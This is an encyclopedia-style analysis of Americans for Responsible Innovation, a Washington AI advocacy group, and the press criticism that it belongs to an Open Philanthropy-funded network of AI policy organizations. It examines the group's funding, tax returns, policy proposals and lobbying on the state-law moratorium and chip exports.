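# Americans for Responsible Innovation and the criticism of AI policy groups funded by Open Philanthropy

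## The first reports on Open Philanthropy's money in AI policy, 2023 to mid-2024

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington advocacy group that presses for laws on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Its critics say it belongs to a network of AI policy groups that depend on one funder, Open Philanthropy, and follow one philosophy, effective altruism. Some critics call everyone in the network a "doomer", a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may destroy humanity. The accusation took shape before ARI was publicly active, in a series of press reports about other organizations in the autumn of 2023. A single Politico reporter wrote most of them.

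### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. It started at Oxford, and an early favorite was the mosquito net, one of the cheapest known ways to save a life. Many adherents later reasoned that people who do not yet exist count morally, and that there may be trillions of them. An event that wiped out humanity would then be far worse than the deaths alone, and even a small cut in its probability would be very valuable. This view, called longtermism, helped move engineered pandemics and advanced AI up the movement's list of causes.

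Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy nonprofit, complained in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), Politico's long profile of the movement in Washington, that such reasoning can mean "putting a lot of weight on very unlikely existential risks". The most ardent adherents would reject the word "unlikely", because they expect that within years or even months there will be an AI that nobody can control. At those odds, the argument hardly depends on the trillions.

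Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the grantmaker closest to the movement. According to its *Governance* page, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of its grants and cover its running costs. It funds AI policy work because governments can make rules to prevent a catastrophe before it happens, and few people in government were thinking about one caused by AI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended this priority in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, arguing that data on disasters that have not yet happened will always be thin, but that this does not make the worry baseless. He said critics had also called Open Philanthropy's pandemic work speculative, and that when COVID came, its staff wished they had done more sooner.

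Two categories of organization in American tax law come up throughout the dispute. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts, but the law tightly limits its lobbying and bars it from election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group, legally a "social welfare" organization, which may lobby freely and need not publish its donors. Open Philanthropy has entities of both kinds, and ARI is a 501(c)(4) with a sister charity. Critics, including Campaign Legal Center in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), apply the term "dark money" to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. Funding networks are hard to map because a gift to a 501(c)(4) may be visible only if the giver discloses it.

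### Politico's investigation of October 2023

On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, in Bordelon's words, Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first cohort. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover such salaries.

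The story was newsworthy because of where the fellows worked. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing scheme for AI companies; his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Some of these placements were less significant than they appear. Young's office said its fellow was a biosecurity specialist with "limited involvement in AI policymaking", and a Commerce Committee aide said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

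The fellowships cost far less than the grants to think tanks. By Bordelon's count, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a defense think tank, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several grants, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organized a public letter on the "risk of extinction from AI", received $5.2 million.

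Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its long-term mission. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company.

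From this material Bordelon's sources drew two charges.

One criticism was that the network would distract lawmakers from other problems with AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that they would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and called the network's picture of AI risk "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, added that Congress could not simply do both, because it pays attention to a technology once, briefly, and then moves on.

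Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk, and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it funded many AI policy grantees who did not much share its worries about catastrophe, and that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Bordelon found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy text that is in tension with Zwetsloot's account. In it, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that it expected no particular worldview.

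These replies concern intentions, but the diversion charge is mostly about effects. A fellowship with no policy goal can still change what an office talks about if enough of its fellows arrive with the same worry. But the critics had not shown that this happened. They would have needed an example such as a bill on biased hiring software that stalled because a committee had turned to bioweapons, and Bordelon's sources offered none. The closest evidence was in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, where Representative Ted Lieu said that very few of the people pressing him about AI wanted rules on facial recognition. His remark supports the critics' account of who was approaching lawmakers, but it doesn't establish whether Congress would otherwise have acted.

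The other charge was regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they should restrain. It centered on licensing, under which a company would need the government's permission to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed licensing, and Altman, Matheny at RAND and Paul Scharre at CNAS had urged Congress to adopt it. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the terms of a license, so the scheme "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", and OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the winners.

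Levine replied that Open Philanthropy, its funders and its grantees were not trying to make money. Levine said the 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised that any return on the Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them, and so help start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems.

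Levine and Raji had different competitors in mind. A start-up that makes a small model for dentists would benefit, or at least lose nothing, if only the largest companies needed a license. But a start-up that wants to compete with those companies would have to cover licensing costs that they can already afford. The capture argument therefore works as an objection to licensing, whatever its supporters' motives, but is much weaker as an explanation of those motives. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition would be odd if Anthropic's allies were promoting licensing to give it a monopoly.

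A third objection did not depend on anyone's motives. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Zwetsloot answered that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not reply when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from there, and Levine would not give a figure for spending after the first grant. Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, so Horizon depended heavily on its founding patrons that year. It was hardly a partisan operation, since the same report counted nine fellows placed with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. The report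 also cited a source close to Horizon who described fellows who doubted both effective altruism and export controls.

### Semafor's article and the arrival of ARI

None of this concerned ARI, which became publicly known a week later, on 20 October, through *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). The article, published by the news site Semafor, listed several young, well-funded groups and described ARI as "previously unreported". Its evidence on ARI was limited to a job listing, in which ARI planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy", and a few facts about Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment with his father and had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard. Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was funding the project entirely himself.

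That last statement, about money, sets ARI apart from the other groups in the article. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) drew on Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. Another new group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had anonymous donors from technology and finance. Matsakis wrote that most of the new groups had links to EA, and ARI's link dated from one man's student years. The statement about money relies on Gastfriend's word and applies only to October 2023. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) reported ARI's public launch in March 2024. ARI later took money from Open Philanthropy, including the $3 million that the funder recorded in *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*.

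Politico did not expose ARI, though critics sometimes write as if it had. No later Politico article that places ARI in the network has surfaced either, though one may exist. ARI's press page, *In the News*, lists a Politico article of 2 September 2026, but that article is about public anger at data centers.

### Three claims inside the word "network"

Critics who call these groups a "network" may mean that the groups share a funder, that they share a belief, that someone directs them, or several of these at once. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a group could fit one description and not the others.

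Shared funding is the easiest to check. It takes grant records and tax filings, and preferably the share of a group's budget that the money makes up, since $1 million is a much smaller share of RAND's budget than of a five-person office's. Bordelon established beyond dispute that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, CSET and the Center for AI Safety, and CSET's spokeswoman confirmed that it was CSET's largest donor. ARI had no Open Philanthropy funding in October 2023.

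It is harder to establish what people believe. Their current statements and proposals are better evidence than the clubs they joined at university, but support for a policy is poor evidence if people outside the movement back it for other reasons, as Altman and Hawley backed licensing. The evidence was still fairly good for the leading figures. Bordelon could call Matheny a luminary of the EA community and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, a well-known effective altruist, and both had urged Congress to take the long-term dangers seriously. The evidence was weaker for the fellows, because nobody had surveyed them.

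Central direction would take much more: instructions from the funder, grants conditional on a position, drafts that several groups submit as their own, or groups that change their position after being funded. The 2023 reports contain three pieces of evidence that might qualify. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that IAPS had been coordinating with CNAS, which also had Open Philanthropy money. Alstott had emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, saying that about 40 congressional staffers had seen it and asking the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said that the plan was not final and that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, claimed in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had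 pressed researchers to frame their work around global catastrophes to win further grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant, and that the funder had never paid it to study existential risks.

Connell's allegation is the most serious of the three, but even if entirely true, it describes managers guessing at what a rich funder would like, not following the funder's orders. Such guessing is still a real form of influence, and it may change a field more thoroughly than orders would. Two grantees who coordinate are not taking orders either, and the Omidyar Network belongs to a different billionaire. If Open Philanthropy did have a position on licensing, it had failed to impose it on Anthropic, even though its own program officer sat on Anthropic's board.

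### Did reporters treat philanthropy as sinister and lobbying as normal?

People sympathetic to Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded objected to the coverage. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the effective altruism movement's online forum, the opening post objected to hints that Open Philanthropy was "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy", and a commenter accused Politico of a history of bad faith. The complaints grew sharper in early 2024, when Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy had hired their first lobbyists and each spent close to $100,000 in three months. Critics told him that the effort was a smokescreen to fend off regulation and competition. *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an essay, argues that reporters pursue the skeptics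 even though those who want AI built as fast as possible outspend them by at least 200 to one.

The lobbying figures support the complaint. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in 2023, according to a TIME report based on OpenSecrets data, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $80,000. The company totals cover taxes, antitrust and other issues as well as AI. They also leave out most of what Open Philanthropy paid for, since a fellow's salary or a think tank's report does not count as lobbying. By Matsakis's count, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI by October 2023. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favor of EA, referring to fellows and staff. Both sides could claim to be outspent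 because one counted lobbying and the other counted fellows and staff.

Bordelon's other work weakens the charge of a double standard. In December 2023 he reported, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The companies supplied about 35 percent of the money, and the idea for the program came from a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI. Horizon had also contributed $150,000. Two of the offices, Heinrich's and Rounds's, already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Bordelon again asked Stretton for his view, and Stretton called the arrangement a conflict of interest, as he had Horizon's.

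In the spring of 2024 Bordelon turned to the companies' lobbying. He described a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch taking part. He called it an "influence web", an image similar to the one he had used for Open Philanthropy, and said it was getting lawmakers to back away from strict safety rules. He gave two examples. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, had talked with IBM and its allies for months and now called licensing "the wrong path". Lieu had once been "freaked out" by AI and was now unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. But Lieu had already been noncommittal in November 2023, when a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns of AI catastrophe, cornered him at a film screening. In this reporting too, the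 evidence of who paid is stronger than the evidence of what the money achieved.

The complaint is therefore wrong about whose money Bordelon investigated, but it is stronger as a criticism of tone. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* included details that are irrelevant to who should pay for a Senate fellow, such as that effective altruists in Washington shared group houses, leaned toward polyamory and struck one biosecurity researcher as a "cult".

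## The launch of Americans for Responsible Innovation and its account of its funding

ARI launched publicly on 6 March 2024. In Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*, published the same day, Carson answered a common complaint in Silicon Valley that Washington does not know how to regulate AI. He pointed out that the government already has different tools for regulating drugs, airplanes, banks and nuclear plants, and argued that it could adapt them to AI.

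Carson, a Democrat, became interested in AI as Under Secretary of the Army, when he concluded that it would transform warfare. Because of ChatGPT, he came to believe that Congress needed advice on AI's civilian effects from people outside Silicon Valley. ARI's advisers included Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford, and Diane Rinaldo, a former acting head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Douglass Calidas, who had worked for Senators Joe Manchin and Amy Klobuchar, handled relations with Congress. Most of them had conventional Washington backgrounds, and Axios called only Gastfriend an effective altruist.

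In their launch statement, Carson and Gastfriend divided ARI's work into current harms (such as algorithmic bias), national security, and "emerging risks". Fears of catastrophe would belong under the last of these, though they do not mention extinction there.

### The five proposals and their models

ARI's first proposal was an AI Auditing Oversight Board. A public company chooses and pays the firm that audits its books, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect and discipline auditors. ARI wanted a similar board to oversee the firms that AI developers hire to examine their systems. Financial auditors, however, check a company's books against accounting standards. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that a separate private body writes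 these standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission recognizes them. AI auditors had no comparable standards in 2024, and a board that inspects auditors can do little without them.

ARI's second proposal was to give more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Axios thought this would probably make NIST the leading federal regulator of AI, even though NIST issues no binding rules. ARI has since treated this lack of regulatory power as an advantage, because companies trust NIST. In October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, ARI and the technology industry's trade association ITI led a coalition of more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, into law. The unit has since become the Center for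 AI Standards and Innovation. In *Our Priorities*, ARI still asks Congress to codify it.

ARI took its third idea from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded during the Cold War, whose members agree on what nuclear equipment they will export and on what conditions, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply turn to another. An AI Suppliers Group of democracies, led by the United States, would coordinate the AI supply chain, presumably the advanced chips and the machines that make them. The analogy is loose because the Soviet Union belonged to the nuclear group from the start. A group of allies is easier to assemble and can withhold goods from a rival, but it cannot get the rival to restrict its own exports.

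The fourth proposal, "Know Your Customer" rules, came from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are before handling their money. ARI wanted similar checks to limit who could train AI models on American cloud computers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already made the case for such checks. The most advanced models need so much computing power that cloud providers have become a key part of the supply chain, and the United States leads the world in providing that power. A government that monitors the providers might therefore notice a dangerous project early.

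The Biden administration was already pursuing this idea when ARI launched. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that the Commerce Department had proposed a rule on foreign customers who train powerful models on American clouds, and was taking comments until 29 April. WSGR, a law firm, noted that providers would have to judge whether a customer might be training a model that could assist cyberattacks. Providers would find it much harder to make that judgment than to check a customer's identity.

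The last idea ARI borrowed from cybersecurity, and the one it developed most fully, was the incident database. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposed a voluntary national hub at NIST where developers, whistleblowers, researchers and the public could report AI failures. Its models included the National Vulnerability Database, which is NIST's catalog of software flaws, and the confidential system through which aviation workers report safety problems. People could give their names to the hub's staff alone, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation. The hub would also collect reports of "hazards", situations that have not yet led to an incident but plausibly could. The paper's examples range from a tenant-screening program accused of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants, whose maker agreed to pay more than $2 million, to the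 use of AI in making biological weapons. ARI backed two bills on the subject, including the Secure AI Act of Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican.

A person could support all five proposals without believing that AI threatens humanity. They do not include licensing, the policy at the center of the 2023 accusations of regulatory capture. The proposals on chips and cloud computing make most sense to someone who thinks the largest models are the most dangerous, but China hawks want tight control of chips for their own reasons. ARI's *Ten Principles for AI Policy* declines to predict how fast AI will advance and asks for policies that would work under anything from stagnation to "hypergrowth". It also prefers voluntary measures to mandates where voluntary measures would be enough. The platform is therefore weak evidence that the groups in the alleged network share beliefs,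 though there is much better evidence that they share funding.

### The donors, from the founders to Coefficient Giving

Gastfriend said in October 2023 that he was paying for ARI himself. By the launch, the seed money came from both founders, Axios reported. ARI took in about $502,000 in 2023 and spent about $23,000, according to Impala, a database of nonprofits. In the launch statement, Carson and Gastfriend wrote that "we are funded by individuals" and not by industry, to avoid conflicts of interest.

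The part of ARI's account about individuals soon went out of date. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $3 million over two years each for ARI and its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). Both grants were for general support, so the recipients could decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy filed both under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That shows why it gave, but a funder that fears catastrophe may also support a group that works on deepfakes if it expects the same agencies and laws to matter later.

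The Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) dates from 2024 and is a 501(c)(3), so the law restricts its lobbying. Its *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* explains that ARI lobbies for particular bills while CRI does research and educates policymakers. The two may share resources under a legal agreement, but each must spend its donations on its own work. They also share leaders. CRI's 2024 tax return, which Siviq republishes, lists Carson as president, Gastfriend as executive director, and no paid staff. Almost all of CRI's spending that year was one $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy organization, for events. CRI's people attended these events to check how the money was used.

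The tax records suggest that ARI's grant was made in 2024. The money came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) whose directors include Moskovitz and Tuna, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Impala dates the grant to 2024, while Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists it under 2025, at $2,948,728, which is probably the $3 million minus the usual small accounting discount for the part due later. The grant cannot be from 2023, because ARI's whole revenue that year was a sixth of it. At the end of 2024, donors had promised ARI $3.1 million that they had not yet paid, which fits the 2024 date. The unpaid amount for CRI was exactly $1.5 million, half of a $3 million grant. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had paid CRI for the first year and not yet for the second, but CRI's public return omits donors' names, so this is an inference.

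Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) now names its main supporters. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists three organizations, which are Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, and Inclusive Abundance Action. It also lists Brad and Julie Carson, Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman as individual supporters. ARI discloses these names although a 501(c)(4) need not, so "dark money" is a poor description of its current funding. But the list gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether a donor pays for most of ARI's work or for a single report.

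### How much of the budget was Open Philanthropy's?

The grants total $6 million over two years, or about $3 million a year if spread evenly. This can be compared with the 2024 returns for ARI and CRI, which Siviq republishes.

| | ARI | CRI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $5.24 million | $4.63 million | $9.88 million |
| Spending in 2024 | $2.59 million | $0.95 million | $3.55 million |
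| One year of the Open Philanthropy grant | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| One year of the grant as a share of 2024 revenue | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| The whole grant as a share of 2024 revenue | 57% | 65% | 61% |

The last two rows differ so much because both groups use accrual accounting, under which a nonprofit generally counts a grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if half the money will arrive a year later. If Open Philanthropy made both promises in 2024, that year's revenue includes the whole $6 million, and the bottom row is the right one. Open Philanthropy would then have supplied more than half of what each group raised in 2024. The 30 percent figure divides one year of the grant by a total that includes both years, so it understates how much ARI and CRI depended on Open Philanthropy.

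ARI depended on pledged money to stay open. It recorded $5.2 million in contributions for 2024 but had received only about $2.1 million of that by the end of the year. It then held about $265,000 in cash and savings, little more than its average monthly spending that year. The return doesn't identify who had pledged the other $3.1 million, but the sum is slightly larger than Open Philanthropy's entire grant, so at least one other donor must have owed ARI money.

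A charity has to show on its tax return that its support does not come from too few people. For this test, CRI added up the amount by which each large donor's giving exceeded 2 percent of CRI's total support, or about $93,000. The excess came to $3.4 million, so donors who each gave more than $93,000 supplied at least three quarters of CRI's contributions. Such a concentrated donor base is not unusual for a charity in its first year.

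This evidence doesn't establish Open Philanthropy's share of ARI's budget for 2025 or 2026. Siviq's latest returns for the two groups cover 2024, and there are no public figures for other donors' gifts since then. The funder may also have given more than the two known grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which adds up grants in the field, counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants and lists the non-public total as unknown. Open Philanthropy was very probably ARI's largest donor in 2024, but any percentage given for its share of ARI's budget today is a guess.

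Critics are also interested in how much of the money went to lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported to the Senate that it spent $230,000 on lobbying from July to September of that year, an annual rate of $920,000. Its tax return shows $467,500 in fees to two outside lobbying firms during 2024. The two figures overlap because an organization's own lobbying report is supposed to include what it pays to outside firms. ARI has since expanded its lobbying, hiring another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in 2026. That year Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, put ARI's federal lobbying spending at $2.81 million, probably a running total over several years. In September 2026 ARI announced regional teams to work on state legislation.

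One year of Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI would have been more than enough to cover all of its lobbying in 2024, but no public record shows that the grant was used for this. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* notes that the fund's grantees may lobby with its money. General support, however, goes into the same account as a grantee's other money. If the founders' gifts paid the lobbyists and Open Philanthropy's paid the rent, ARI would have done the same work. The grant made ARI bigger, and its lobbying grew along with the rest of its work.

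### What the donor rule leaves out

ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from entities outside the United States, and that it runs "fully independently of our donors". CRI makes a similar promise about industry and donors. Outsiders can partly check ARI's claim about its funding sources against the list of donors, but its claim of independence is harder to check because it is about how people behave in private.

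Under this rule, ARI cannot accept money from OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta or a foreign government. Many Washington think tanks take corporate money, so ARI gives up some obvious income by refusing it from the AI developers on whom it wants Congress to impose duties. It names no corporations among its donors.

But the rule applies only to the direct donor. A person who owns a large stake in an AI company may still give, as may a foundation that such a person finances. This matters for ARI because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. He has promised to give away any return, which removes much of the personal motive, but his causes would still benefit from the company's success. Employees of AI companies may also give in their own names, and a nonprofit may pass along money whose source ARI does not know. The rule also covers only ARI, so it does not apply to Anthropic's later gift to Public First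 Action, a separate political group that Carson helps to lead.

ARI can therefore accurately say that it takes no corporate money, but the claim in its *Ten Principles* that it offers expertise "without financial conflicts of interest" is too strong. ARI has also changed its account of what protects it from such conflicts. At the launch it cited its funding by individuals. Once foundations were funding it, it cited the absence of money from corporations and foreign entities. ARI never promised to refuse foundation money, but a reader of the launch statement might fairly have expected a different list of donors.

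ARI's claim that it runs independently of its donors cannot be literally true, because two of the named donors are its president and executive director. ARI presumably means its outside donors, and the available evidence mildly supports that claim. Its 2024 return lists Carson, Gastfriend and Thomas Adelson as board members, none of whom was a director or officer of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Nobody from the fund sat on CRI's board either. Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic, where its own program officer had a board seat.

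The order of events also supports ARI's case. It published its five proposals in March 2024, when Axios knew of no money except the founders', and it was still asking for incident databases and a stronger NIST after the grant. If Open Philanthropy had been giving instructions, ARI would probably have dropped a proposal or added a new one once the money came. A simpler explanation is that Open Philanthropy looked for and found a group that already wanted roughly what it wanted, which is how most grantmaking works. But the grant would look the same from outside with or without conditions, so only the grant agreement or the correspondence could show whether there were any.

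The closest thing to donor influence in ARI's policy work involves Inclusive Abundance, not Open Philanthropy. Robusto wrote the memo on incident reporting "with support from Inclusive Abundance", whose political arm is on ARI's list of donors. The memo discloses this support beside the author's name, and ARI had proposed incident databases ten months earlier, so the memo is weak evidence of a donor setting the agenda.

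ARI's accounts make it plausible that its staff guess at a funder's wishes, as Connell alleged happened at Johns Hopkins. A group with a month's cash and most of its future income in pledges has to think about whether its funders will renew their support. No one has produced a case of such guessing at ARI, and one would be hard to find because the evidence would be something the staff chose not to write.

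## The "doomer" label and ARI's answer, 2025

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a January essay for Palladium Magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) listed ARI among "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists", along with the Center for AI Safety, IAPS, Pause AI and others. He admitted that the word "doomer" was rude and coined by opponents, but he knew no other short name that people would understand. He used it to mean people who expect computers smarter than humans within a few decades at most, and think such computers will probably wipe out humanity unless someone first solves a very hard engineering problem.

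Landau-Taylor argued that doomers bring about what they fear. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the father of the movement. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In each case, Landau-Taylor argued, people heard that AI could be immensely powerful and set out to build it. He predicted that lobbying would have the same effect on the government. If ARI and the others persuaded it that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous for private companies, he expected it to develop AI for the military, as it has done with powerful technologies for a century.

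Landau-Taylor's history is stronger than his prediction, which assumes that the government needs lobbyists to tell it that AI matters. But Carson, who helped run the Army under Obama, calls the military "obsessed with AI" in Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*. Landau-Taylor also offered no evidence about ARI beyond its place on the list. Much of his essay argues that delaying AI is pointless because American institutions are getting worse and the government would be less competent by the time AI arrived, but none of ARI's launch proposals included a delay.

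The military argument applies more to ARI, which presents AI to Congress as a matter of national power. Carson's views on this have changed. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk he gave in May, Carson (2025) said that an AI revolution in warfare was "not yet and maybe never" and called the military's enthusiasm "a bit of a fad". He added that arms races usually prove foolish and expensive. Ten months later, in The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson* (2026), he said that AI was going to transform military power, and he agreed with a retired general who was "mortified" that the government had left AI to private companies. That is nearly the message Landau-Taylor had warned against, but Carson proposed that the companies report to a civilian department such as Commerce or Energy, which is very different from a military program.

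Landau-Taylor wrote in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the doomers have no agreed platform. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China. Some want safety tests that others dismiss as "safetywashing". This disagreement weakens the network claim, because a centrally directed group would be unlikely to differ so much. In a discussion of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the idea of a single doomer movement.

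### The moratorium on state AI laws

ARI's main fight in the spring of 2025 was over who may regulate AI. The House had passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it set no federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

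On 4 June Americans for Responsible Innovation used Bluesky to publicize a letter in which 260 state lawmakers of both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Later that month the group released research on how the moratorium would affect children's online safety and consumer protection, and invited reporters to a press conference with Republican state lawmakers. Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the moratorium. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the opposition came to include Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Steve Bannon and 17 Republican governors. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

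Carson has since said that ARI led the coalition. ARI was one of its organizers and hosted the lawmakers' letter on its website. But in Woolf's account, Republican politicians and Bannon made the decisive moves, and ARI appears only through its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, who credits Senator Josh Hawley with being among the first to call for the proposal's defeat. These allies had their own reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected on grounds that did not depend on effective altruism. She wanted her state to keep regulating lightly, but the moratorium would have undone a law to protect children that her legislature had just passed.

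ARI objected to having no rules at all, but it did not reject preemption in principle. In July it wrote that Congress could replace state laws if it passed "meaningful guardrails" of its own.

### The GAIN AI Act

By September ARI was arguing that American AI companies should get more chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican and a China hawk, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It dealt with the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models, a market that Nvidia dominates. In August the White House had announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell chips in China if the government got 15 percent of the sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*.

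Under the Senate's text, a chipmaker that wanted a license to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern" had to certify three things, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025): that it had given American buyers the first chance to buy the chips through a public notice, that it had no backlog of American orders for them, and that it could not "reasonably foresee" the sale causing such a backlog in the next 12 months. It also had to show that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. About two dozen countries, including China, counted as countries of concern.

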